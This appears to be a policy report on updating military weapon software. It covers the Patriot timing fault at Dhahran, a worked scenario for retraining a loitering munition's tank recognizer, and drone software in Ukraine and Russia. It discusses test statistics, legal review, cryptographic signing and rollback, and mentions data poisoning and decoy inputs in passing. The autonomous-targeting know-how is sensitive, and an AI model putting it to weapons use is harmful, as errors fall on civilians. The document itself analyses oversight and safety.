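- **February 11:** The project office receives the Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours.
- **February 16:** It releases software that corrects the time calculation.
- **February 21:** It warns Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and tells them that a software change is on its way. The message does not specify how long is too long.
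- **February 25:** Alpha Battery, after more than 100 hours of continuous operation, fails to track the Scud.
- **February 26:** The corrected software reaches Dhahran.

The engineers needed five days to produce the correction, and delivery took another ten. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

An earlier article, the Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), draws on Army documents that the Associated Press obtained. It reports that the tape with the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24 but reached Alpha only after the attack. This fits GAO's dates if the tape spent two days elsewhere in the country. The article contradicts GAO in reporting that technicians sent crews no alert. GAO is probably more reliable here, because it had interviewed the project's officials and describes what the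 alert contained.

Alpha had been running for at least 100 hours at the time of the attack, so its last restart was no later than the afternoon of February 21, the day of the warning. The battery would have passed the 20-hour limit by about midday on February 22 and probably could not have tracked any Scud for the next three days. Iraq fired two at Dhahran before dawn on February 23. According to the Department of Defense, one was not a threat and the other broke up in flight. This may be why nobody discovered the fault then.

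On the evening of the attack, the battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, watched the Scud on a monitor in an underground bunker. As it came within about 20 miles of the air base, he could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. A person was supervising the system and recognized the failure, but too late to do anything about it, because a missile at 3,750 miles per hour covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds and restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds.

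### How people could have prevented the failure

The earliest opportunity to prevent the failure came when engineers added the more accurate time conversion. They could have searched the program for every place that converted the clock time and changed them all together. A reviewer who checked only that the new subroutine worked would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the places that did not use it.

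Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data with a single multiplication. They corrected the software but never worked out how long crews could safely run the old version in the meantime. They assumed that only the Israeli units ran a Patriot for 8 hours or more at a time.

The same assumption weakened the warning of February 21. Officials saw no need for more detailed guidance, so a crew that read the message could not tell whether the limit was 10 hours or 100. An order to restart every eight hours would have protected the only working battery covering the barracks without any new software. Over 100 hours, the battery would have restarted 12 times and been out of action for at most 18 minutes. Where more than one battery was working, neighboring crews could have staggered their restarts. Alpha's crew had no such instruction, and the House Committee on Governmental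 Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found no fault with the troops who operated the system.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, attributes the failure to the distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Technical specialists knew about the fault but did not know how crews used the weapon. That explanation is convincing, but the study goes too far in adding that better organization within the Army could not have prevented the failure. The Army's own project office wrote the warning and could have specified how many hours the system could safely run.

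Faster delivery would also have helped, but each software change required shutting a Patriot down for at least one to two hours. With the other battery out of service, this would have left Dhahran's air base with little or no protection. On February 16, while the Patriot battery at Al Jubayl was down for maintenance, a Scud landed in the harbor there, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier. It caused no casualties. Restarting Alpha's system would have taken only 90 seconds, so it was the safer option until the tape arrived.

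The Army might have found the fault sooner if its own batteries had recorded their performance. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. The project office therefore depended on data from Israel.

Without those recordings, the cause of the failure also remains slightly uncertain. Military spokesmen at first blamed the Scud's breakup and tumbling flight. Army investigators later judged the software to be the most likely cause, but concluded that nobody would ever be sure of the exact reason. GAO was more definite, and its check of the code shows the fault was large enough to cause the failure.

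The software fault took away a chance to protect the soldiers, but that chance may have been small even with a working range gate. By 1992 the Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed only 25 percent of the Scud warheads they engaged, and the House committee found a strong case for just 9 percent.

### Comparison with weapons that learn

*Machine Failing* argues that experience with older military software should be the basis for understanding the risks of military AI, although AI will add new risks. The Dhahran failure supports this for updates that people make, but is weak evidence about weapons that learn in the field. The Patriot's error followed a simple formula, so one measurement was enough to predict when tracking would fail, but no such formula exists for a loitering munition that retrains its own tank recognizer.

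Another difference is that the Patriot failed to fire at a real missile, whereas the main danger of a learning recognizer is that it attacks something it should not. A single failure is also not enough to estimate how often updates go wrong.

The case shows that a weapon's behavior can change even when its software is frozen. A munition with a frozen recognizer can still build up errors in its clocks, counters and navigation software during use. Testers therefore need to run the whole weapon for at least as long as crews will. Designers could also have the weapon restart itself on a schedule that people have approved, as long as the restart cannot begin during an attack.

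Partial updates are at least as dangerous in a weapon with a trained model. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's recognizer for snow, and the new version gives every vehicle a lower score, so they lower the attack threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If some munitions receive the new threshold but keep the old recognizer, they will mistake about 60 tractors in 1,000 for tanks instead of 8, even though the new recognizer and threshold passed their tests together.

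## One urgent update, step by step: tires that hide tanks

The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after engineers finished it. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a case in which an army would want a fix within hours. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, the army's autonomous weapons stop recognizing the tanks as military objectives, and the army needs new software before the enemy changes the disguise.

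Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the scenario in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. They cover only the legal review. The table adds the other steps, using the loitering munition with the tank recognizer as the example. "Practice" marks a step that a military has publicly described taking, "rule" marks a step that a published rule requires, and "proposal" marks a step that fits neither description.

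| Step | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the failure | The crew and intelligence staff | Practice in the US Navy |
| 2. Collect and label images | Intelligence analysts | Rule in Britain on how to handle the data |
| 3. Retrain the recognizer | Engineers, often a contractor's | Practice in the US Navy |
| 4. Repeat old tests and add new ones | A separate test team | Rule in Britain and the United States |
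| 5. Sort the update by legal risk | A lawyer close to the unit | Proposal; the US Army reviews centrally |
| 6. Approve it | The official who owns the risk | Rule in Britain; in the United States, senior officials decide if it exceeds the earlier approval |
| 7. Sign the file cryptographically | The approving office | Proposal |
| 8. Release it to a few units | The theater commander | Proposal; one US carrier group has tried changes early |
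| 9. Brief the operators | The unit commander | Rule in Britain, in general terms |
| 10. Log and monitor results | The unit and the test team | Rule in Britain on monitoring |
| 11. Roll back if necessary | Any commander stops use; the approving office restores the old version | Rule in Britain on stopping use; proposal for the rollback |

No army appears to have published the path of a single update through all eleven steps.

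### From a missed tank to a new recognizer

Suppose a bare tank scores 0.95 and the same tank covered in tires scores 0.75. The munition attacks only at 0.9 or above, so it flies past the covered tank and returns. The munition's crew watch the recording, see the tank and report it. Intelligence staff then check other footage to find out whether one tank crew improvised the cover or a whole brigade is using it.

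The commander has to decide what crews should do until the new software arrives. They might use drones whose operators choose each target. The delay can get the army's own soldiers killed, but a munition that fails to recognize a tank doesn't fire, so the old software puts civilians in no more danger than before.

Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would be the quickest fix, but in the earlier example that raised the number of tractors the recognizer mistook for tanks from 8 to 60 per 1,000. Retraining takes longer but may avoid the extra errors.

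Engineers may have only a few dozen images of tire-covered tanks. To get more, they can put tires on their own tanks and photograph them from the air. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) recommends using training data from sensors like those on the fielded system. It also allows giving rare objects extra weight in the data. Teams must keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and an independent check, and must record where all of it came from.

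If every tire in the labeled training data is on a tank, the recognizer may learn to treat tires as a sign of a tank. But tractors have large tires, farmers weigh down silage covers with old ones, and trucks carry them to the dump. The training set therefore needs many pictures of tires without tanks. An enemy who guesses that the army has made this update could also leave tires on barns to waste the army's munitions. JSP 936 requires a security analysis that covers misleading inputs like these as well as poisoned training data.

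The directive requires tests of both existing and new behavior after retraining, to find out whether the recognizer has lost any earlier ability. For this update, the test team needs images of bare tanks, tire-covered tanks, tractors, tires on their own, and crews waving white flags. The team should set the pass marks before it sees any results.

### How many clean tests are enough?

The most important number is p, the rate at which the new recognizer mistakes a tractor for a tank. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is exactly 1 percent, the chance of 299 trials without a mistake is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. If the new version makes no mistakes in 299 trials, the testers can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent.

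The general formula is n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small. So after n clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance of at least one mistake in a flight past 50 tractors, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 92% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% |
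| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |

The last column shows that a rate of 1 percent is a poor standard for a munition that passes many tractors. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

The test is also hard to pass. The recognizer that the reviewers originally approved mistakes 0.8 percent of tractors for tanks, which is below 1 percent, yet it would have only a 9 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. Testers can allow mistakes if they run more trials, and allowing one requires 473. They need about 7,000 trials to have an even chance of showing that a recognizer with a true rate of 0.8 percent is below 1 percent. They have to choose the number of trials and allowed mistakes in advance, because extending a test after each mistake until the recognizer passes makes a false pass more likely.

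Time pressure creates a similar problem. Suppose engineers retrain the recognizer ten times overnight and test each version on 299 new images. If every version has a true rate of 1 percent, each has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The engineers would naturally send that one to the front. The test team should therefore know how many versions failed before it, and should retest the chosen version on unused images.

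The formula also assumes independent trials, but photographs of the same tractor are not independent. If 300 images show 30 tractors from ten angles each, and the recognizer gets each tractor either always right or always wrong, the team has run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is almost 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

### What simulation can replace

*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that militaries can field software faster than they can objectively assess it. Live flights are too slow to test an update due within hours. At forty minutes each, 299 flights would take one munition about 200 hours, and 2,995 would take about 2,000 hours, so most of the trials have to run on computers.

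A computer can replay thousands of recorded images through the new recognizer in minutes. It can rearrange the tires on a virtual tank, change the light, add dust and cut the radio link. Testers can place virtual civilians in spots that would be too dangerous for real people. Simulation is therefore good at repeating old tests and finding faults in the program around the recognizer, such as one that keeps a munition circling after its time limit.

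But 2,995 clean trials in simulation show only that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent in the simulated world. The recognizer may respond differently to virtual rubber than to real rubber, even if the virtual rubber looks right to a person, or it may depend on some feature of the simulated images that real ones lack. JSP 936 warns that AI can respond to different features of data than people do. If a team tests in an environment other than the final system, the directive requires the team to analyze, understand and mitigate the differences.

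Twenty clean live flights alone would prove little, since they leave an upper bound of 14 percent on the error rate. They are more useful as a check on the simulator. The team can use it to predict each flight's scores, then compare them with the real ones. If tire-covered tanks score 0.93 in simulation but 0.81 in the air, the thousands of simulated trials no longer support the update.

A simulator can include only the disguises its programmers have thought of. The enemy may switch from tires to hay bales the day after the update arrives.

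### Faster legal reviews

The US Army's National Security Law Division currently reviews the service's weapons centrally. The division must review a fielded weapon again if soldiers substantially change its purpose or expected effects, because the earlier legal opinion no longer holds. McKee and Colclough call this centralized process "a single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with changes at the front.

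A lawyer cannot tell from the request alone whether the tire update falls under that rule. The munition's purpose is still to attack tanks, but its effects depend on how often the new recognizer mistakes tractors and silage covers for tanks. Legal triage should therefore come after the regression test, although a lawyer can help plan the test.

It also matters whether an update adds attacks or prevents them. The tire update makes the munition attack vehicles that it previously ignored. A fix that made it hold fire near silage covers could go through a shorter check, because the worst likely result is a missed tank. (Even that fix needs a test, in case it has disturbed something else.)

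Headquarters could save time by approving a range of changes in advance. McKee and Colclough suggest reviewing the base system once, then having lawyers in the theater of operations review modifications. They also want the Army to define when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review. For the munition, headquarters might set limits such as tanks only, farmland only, the same flight time and a tractor error rate below 0.1 percent. Lawyers in the theater would then only have to confirm that an update stayed within those limits.

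The tire update could meet all four limits and the weapon could still attack silage covers, because nobody had thought to list the covers. A range of this kind must also require engineers who teach the recognizer a new way to spot a target to test it on civilian objects that share the new feature.

McKee and Colclough would also let legal advisers in the units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as a weapon matures. A brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers were still experimenting. A lawyer who sits with the developers can ask for pictures of silage covers before training starts, when adding them takes an hour instead of another night. But this lawyer also works beside the commander who wants the update and may have helped design it. A second lawyer outside the unit should read the test results before the munition flies.

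Their third idea is a streamlined board at headquarters that sets priorities and uses AI to screen requests. This would move urgent cases up the queue but leave the same office responsible for all of them. The screening software could also misjudge a request that describes the change as a minor sensor fix.

Reviewers can save the most time by examining the update process once, in addition to each update. They would check how the team labels images, sets pass marks, keeps its data separate and decides who may approve a release. Twenty updates could then rely on one review of the process. In the Australian Army paper *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues argue that militaries should deliberately develop the ability to adapt such systems between engagements. An army that does so has time to get its process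 reviewed before it needs the first urgent fix.

A sound process can still produce a recognizer that leads the weapon to attack the wrong things, and the legal duty concerns the weapon's use. Approving the process can therefore shorten the review of each version but cannot replace that version's test results. The most workable arrangement is to combine an approved process with a pre-approved range, and to send any update that adds a new kind of target to a lawyer outside the unit.

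### Who approves, and under what rules

JSP 936 bases the level of approval on the ethical risk that remains after a team has added safeguards. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a top civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. The command that runs the project can approve minor ones. A project needs a new risk assessment if material changes to its scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. The tire update might therefore remain under the project's existing approval, but the official responsible for the risk would need the test results to know whether it does.

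The directive sets no deadline and has no special route for urgent updates, although it requires risk management to keep pace with development. It also sets no maximum error rate, so each project must choose its own. The UK Ministry of Defence makes the Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major command responsible for having the right processes, policies and escalation methods. The escalation methods determine whom engineers and lawyers call if they disagree about the silage covers at midnight.

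British practice may lag behind the directive. Its cover note calls it in many respects "the aiming point or ideal end state," because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a newer ministry guide sets out the evidence suppliers need at each stage and treats assurance as a repeating cycle.

A life-cycle framework can help an army find decisions that it has assigned to nobody. IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), from the standards body of an international engineering association, is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal duties and determine who is responsible throughout a system's life. It is a white paper and does not bind armies. *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), by the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, makes a similar case for the Pentagon.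 It lists stages that begin before development and end with a decision to "review, reuse, and/or retire" a system. The ninth stage in the *AutoPractices* toolkit has the same name. For the tire update, this last stage includes deciding who removes the update once the enemy has stopped using tires, which an army in a hurry may forget. If nobody removes it, the recognizer still poses the added risk to farms but no longer brings the military benefit.

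JSP 936 is the most useful of these texts to the engineers on the night of the update, since it specifies what they must test and record. But the team can follow it only if the army has the data, access and expertise, which depend on purchasing decisions that officials may have made years earlier. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine such decisions in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report. They conclude that states need to question whether they need an AI system at all, keep or oversee an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each purchasing decision. They also warn that responsibility can become fragmented when a military fields a basic version quickly and improves it in stages. By the fifth tire update, the developer, the test team and the unit may each believe that someone else has checked the whole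 weapon.

### Signing, release and rollback

Once an official has approved the update, each munition has to receive exactly that version. Civilian systems ordinarily check this with cryptographic signing. A computer reduces the update file to a short fingerprint, called a hash. The approving office uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Each munition carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Before installing the file, the munition calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. If an enemy has changed even one character of the file, the check fails and the munition keeps its old software.

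The signature should cover the recognizer, the attack threshold and the target list as one package, so that a munition cannot combine a new threshold with an old recognizer. A partial update of this kind probably caused the failure at Dhahran.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes going further by registering each AI system to an identified legal person and cryptographically tying legal instruments to the system. For the munition, the signed file could include the approving official's name and the conditions of approval, such as daylight use only. JSP 936 requires teams to control versions of AI and its data but does not prescribe signatures.

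A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this file, not that the recognizer is safe. If an enemy poisons the training images, the army itself signs a harmful update, and an enemy who steals the key can sign anything. Requiring two officials to sign with separate keys makes theft harder, and the weapon needs a secure way to replace its keys and signature method if either becomes unsafe.

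An enemy could also send the munition an old version that the army signed but later withdrew because of a fault. Designers usually prevent this by making a device refuse any version older than its current one, but that would also block a rollback. The approving office can solve this by signing a new order, with a new number, for the munition to return to one particular earlier version.

The army should release the update to a few units first. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* lists cascading failure from a single update among the risks of closely connected weapons. Updating only twenty munitions at first limits the harm and exposes common faults. If a fault appears in 10 percent of flights, there is an 88 percent chance that it will appear at least once in twenty flights. A fault that appears in one flight in a thousand will probably go undetected.

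Releasing a weapon in stages also puts the risk of the trial on the people near the first units. The army can reduce that risk by running the new recognizer on reconnaissance drones first, then having a person approve every attack before the first armed munitions carry it out.

The operators need a more precise briefing than the Patriot crews received. It might tell them that the new version recognizes tanks with tires on the hull in daylight, that nobody has tested it at night, and that they should keep search boxes away from farmyards. Before an attack, each munition should transmit its software version, its scores and the images used to produce them.

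Commanders should also know in advance what will trigger a rollback. One confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle should be enough to stop use everywhere until someone has investigated. If a system behaves outside acceptable limits, JSP 936 requires the military to take it out of use pending a review. The old recognizer is still available, but crews who go back to it have to remember that it misses tanks under tires.

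### When someone else holds the code

This sequence works only if the army can retrain the recognizer. The army may have bought only a finished program, while the contractor keeps the training images, learned parameters and tools. In that case, the army's engineers can measure the fault but cannot fix it. They have to send pictures of tire-covered tanks to the contractor and wait for an update.

JSP 936 recommends that those drafting contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns the data, models and tests. Goussac and Boulanin describe a newer arrangement, "AI as a service," in which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. This may produce the tire fix sooner, but it undermines the traditional assumption that the military buys a finished product and tests it against fixed requirements. Goussac and Boulanin want contracts to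 provide for repeated legal assessment as a system changes and to require suppliers to share the documents reviewers need.

A supplier's assurance that the update works is not independent evidence. Goussac and Boulanin propose that states use their own experts, trusted outside evaluators or both. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot platform, the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A service like this could check the tire update without access to the contractor's code, as long as the benchmark includes tires.

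If the weapon is imported, the supplier's government may require an export license for the new model or refuse to help in a war it opposes. JSP 936 recommends checking whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models would restrict Britain's freedom to maintain, modify and upgrade its systems. *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024) points out that wealthy militaries have more control over their infrastructure and supply chains, while poorer ones depend on companies or allies. A poorer army may therefore be fully legally responsible for a recognizer it cannot inspect or change.

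The opposite danger is an update that the buyer did not request. A supplier might retrain the recognizer for another customer and send the result to everyone. The munition could require two signatures on each update, one from the supplier to show where the file came from and one from the buyer to show approval. The buyer could then refuse an update but still could not force the supplier to provide one. In case the supplier stops helping, the buyer needs a contract that would then give it the model and training data, and engineers who have practiced using them.

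### When AI writes the patch

AI can now write much of the software in this sequence, including the program that prepares the images, the training script, the tests and the code that connects the new recognizer to the munition. This makes it more realistic to finish an update within hours, but it leaves people less time to examine each change.

The best evidence comes from a mid-sized civilian software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after the firm's chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the main version. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of merged pull requests per developer doubled, and the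 share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

This is encouraging, since hurried work could easily have led to a larger share of changes being reversed. But if the share stays constant while output doubles, the number of reversed changes doubles too. If 2 percent of a weapon's updates are faulty, an army that goes from 50 updates a year to 100 will field two faulty ones instead of one. Developers also reverse only the faulty changes that someone notices. Customers of a software company may complain within hours, but if an update makes a munition mistake silage covers for tanks, no one may notice until it attacks a farm.

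Review time is limited in any case. A team with six hours a day can spend thirty minutes on each of twelve changes, but only fifteen on each of twenty-four. An official who signs all twenty-four may have read none of them properly. The log would then list a responsible person for each change but contain no evidence that anyone had exercised judgment.

AI-written code affects human review of the recognizer less than review of the ordinary code around it, such as the rule that ends a search after forty minutes. Nobody could read the recognizer's learned parameters before, so approval already depended on tests. A person can read the search rule and see whether it is right, but an army under pressure may stop checking such rules because AI produces too much code to read.

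Officials can keep approval meaningful by limiting how many changes one person may approve in a day. They should require someone to read every change to the attack rules, the mission limits and the code that checks signatures, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The AI that writes a patch should not also choose the tests for that patch, because a misunderstanding about tires could then affect both. People should set the pass marks and keep the verification images where the AI cannot access them.

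The approving official also needs to know that AI wrote the patch. JSP 936 requires products such as documents and images to state that AI helped produce them, but it does not make clear whether a software patch counts as one. It also requires suppliers that use third-party software to explain why the resulting AI still deserves confidence. For the tire update, a useful explanation would identify which parts AI wrote, which parts a person read and which tests a separate team designed. If nobody can supply that explanation by morning, the crews can keep flying the old version, which misses the disguised tanks but has faults the army has already measured.

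## Ukraine: drone software changed during the war

Engineers in Ukraine and Russia face the same task as in the hypothetical update for tire-covered tanks. They retrain drone software during the war as the enemy changes its decoys, camouflage and jamming. Defense ministries and manufacturers readily describe how they train the new models but publish much less about who approves them.

### From footage to a new model

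Ukraine's effort began in 2022 with volunteers who collected and labeled footage from roadside cameras to track Russian vehicles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how they became the Avengers team in the defense ministry's Delta project, which puts battlefield information on a shared map. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, the roadside images became much less useful, and the team switched to drone footage. Volunteers and private companies helped label it under common rules on matters such as resolution and season.

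The team keeps a validation set that shares no material with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes images of the tank in other paint colors, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. Vetted companies can train models inside the ministry's protected environment, on footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude. They mostly train small models, which run on cheap chips and which the team found more accurate than one large model for everything.

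In March 2026 the government opened this data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. Britain signed up on August 24 as the first foreign partner with access to the full archive, Avengers Labs, DroneXL (2026) reported. By then the archive held 5 million labeled frames. A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, supplies more than 100 companies with images of aerial targets. Many of these images are for drones that intercept other drones.

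*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that a detection system trained on the archive processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets. The ministry does not explain how it measured this or give a false-alarm rate. Suppose a month's video shows 1,000 military vehicles and 20,000 civilian ones. The system would find 700 of the military vehicles, but if it mistook 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for targets, it would also produce 1,000 false detections. Without an analyst to discard these, a drone that attacks whatever it detects would attack civilian vehicles.

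Manufacturers sell modules for running a model on a drone. Each module is about the size of a bar of soap and has a computer chip and often a camera. One company, ZIR System, told CSIS that fitting its module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. After that, engineers can replace the recognition software without redesigning the drone.

No reliable public figure exists for how often drones receive new models. CSIS found only that engineers retrain the models frequently. The nearest figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, then updates all the stations remotely. That is a poor guide to how long a drone update should take, because an error in a drone's software can kill someone rather than just raise a false alarm.

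### Final guidance and target selection

Most of the drone software that CSIS described in 2025 guides drones on the final approach to a target. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, a pilot flies the drone, finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. The software then flies the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Interviewees told CSIS that such guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A bad update could make the drone miss or drift toward a neighboring vehicle, but the pilot has still chosen what to attack.

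Autonomous selection depends more on the recognizer. People assign the drone an area, and the software looks for a target there. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine listed this as one of the two most common uses of models trained on its archive. It wrote that the drone then acts "in accordance with the mission logic," which does not specify whether a person must confirm the attack.

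This is a considerable change from early 2025, when CSIS found that fully autonomous weapons had not reached the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about half a percent of that year's production. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now wants AI on every frontline drone and says that new interceptors already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. A month later, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

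### What recovered Russian drones reveal

The best physical evidence of autonomous target selection comes from the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found an Nvidia computer that reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available object-recognition program. V2Us from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

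CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. This is weaker evidence than the missing modems because V2Us recovered a month later still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

Removing the modem was an important modification because it left people no way to stop an attack after launch. The recognizer could have stayed the same, and a log of only software updates would not have shown the change.

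An operator chooses the target for Russia's more common drones. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the cheap Molniya in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. Its guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it. Unlike a recognizer, it therefore does not need retraining for new camouflage, but it also cannot detect that its lock has slipped from a tank to a car. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, and about 400 of the more expensive Lancets. The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, appears to have retrained its neural networks on larger and better datasets.

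| Drone or system | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | The pilot | Flies the final approach |
| Area-search drones (Ukraine) | The software, perhaps with human confirmation | Searches an assigned area |
| Lancet (Russia) | An operator | Refines the final approach |
| Molniya (Russia) | An operator | Follows a contrasting, moving object |
| V2U without a modem (Russia) | Probably the software | Searches, selects and attacks |

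### Who approves a change

Ukraine's defense ministry approves new military equipment through a process called codification. The manufacturer submits a test program, a report confirming each declared characteristic, and draft technical conditions describing the product, according to the ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples*. These documents could serve as a baseline for later updates.

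The law firm Asters, however, describes an experimental procedure under which the ministry buys new products quickly and units try them in combat before they are codified. This improves on the earlier situation, in which, according to the ministry, innovations reached units in a "non-systemic manner." But it also means that some testing happens in real attacks. The government has since changed codification again to get new products to the front faster, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* explains.

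Units can buy drones and components directly, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*. The components may include cameras, which also affect a recognizer's results.

These rules mainly concern new products, and the ministry's public descriptions do not make clear whether a codified module needs new tests after its manufacturer retrains the model. If the technical conditions require only that the module "recognizes armored vehicles at one kilometer", both the old and the new version would meet them, even if the new one mistook far more tractors for tanks. The published criteria for joining Avengers Labs protect the data by screening companies for sanctions and ties to Russia, but they do not require tests of the resulting models.

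A new ministry order bases drone requirements on battlefield data and on how well products have worked in combat, according to Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2026). This should remove software that misses its targets, but it may not expose software that attacks the wrong targets unless someone also counts those mistakes.

Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) sets out guidelines that build on a 2017 defense ministry order on implementing IHL in the armed forces, and it defines an autonomous unmanned system. A year earlier, CSIS found no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in Ukrainian law or policy. It is unclear whether military lawyers review each retrained model, only the original weapon, or neither. Ukraine may well have a confidential procedure,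 as other states do.

Even less is known about who approves software changes in Russia. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly." In August 2025 a volunteer network, Project Archangel, agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov evaluate and select drone designs from independent developers. The agreement gives volunteers a role in deciding what enters mass production, but CSIS does not say who must approve later software changes.

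The Russian company Kronshtadt also offers Mushtra-E, which automates the whole retraining cycle, including checking the data and reinstalling the model. One version is for tactical units in the field, which would train it on footage from their own drones, so units with different footage would have different recognition models. Mushtra-E is better evidence of what Russian developers want than of what units do, because Kronshtadt has often promised more than it delivered and was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025.

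### Frozen models or learning in flight?

People on the ground make all the updates that CSIS and the ministry describe in detail. ZIR's module contains a pretrained model, Zvook's engineers send new software to their microphones, and companies in Avengers Labs train on recorded footage. YOLOv5 also normally runs with fixed parameters. No public evidence shows a drone retraining its recognizer during a flight in this war.

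CSIS's report on Ukraine credits machine learning with allowing a system to "learn from each operation." This could mean that the system learns on board, or that engineers retrain the model with footage from the operation. Retraining by engineers is more likely, because the same report finds that the AI on deployed drones was limited to basic recognition and tracking, and a drone that explodes on its first attack has no later flight in which to use what it learned.

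Tracking software may be a partial exception. Some common tracking programs update their stored picture of the target with every frame so that they can keep following a tank as it turns. This is very limited learning, about one object for a few seconds. It can still go wrong if smoke or a tree hides the tank, because the program may start to learn the appearance of whatever is next to the tank. The manufacturers have not disclosed enough to show which drones use such programs. If a drone does use one, testers should check how often the lock moves to another object.

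### Two readings of the same practice

On a favorable reading, fast updates keep the weapons accurate and leave people in charge. Without updates, a model becomes less accurate as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. People label the footage, retrain the model and install it, and in final guidance a pilot also chooses each target. Ukraine's common labeling rules and separate validation set are good engineering practice. If every new model had to pass a test on the same validation set before release, Ukraine would have much of what a reviewed baseline requires, even with a hundred companies involved.

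Critics could argue that nobody can keep track of so many versions. If 100 companies each maintained two models and updated them monthly, they would release 2,400 versions a year, more than most states could review. Some developers encrypt the software on their drones to stop the enemy from copying it, which may also prevent a unit from checking exactly what it has received. If a one-way drone destroyed itself in an attack on a bus, investigators might be unable to establish which model was on board, let alone who had approved it.

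The favorable reading is more convincing for Ukrainian final guidance, because the pilot's choice limits the damage a bad model can do. The critical reading is stronger for drones that search an area by themselves, because approving the model replaces much of the judgment a pilot would have exercised, and neither government has shown how it approves models. The V2U is the most worrying case, since its operators cannot confirm a target or call off the attack.

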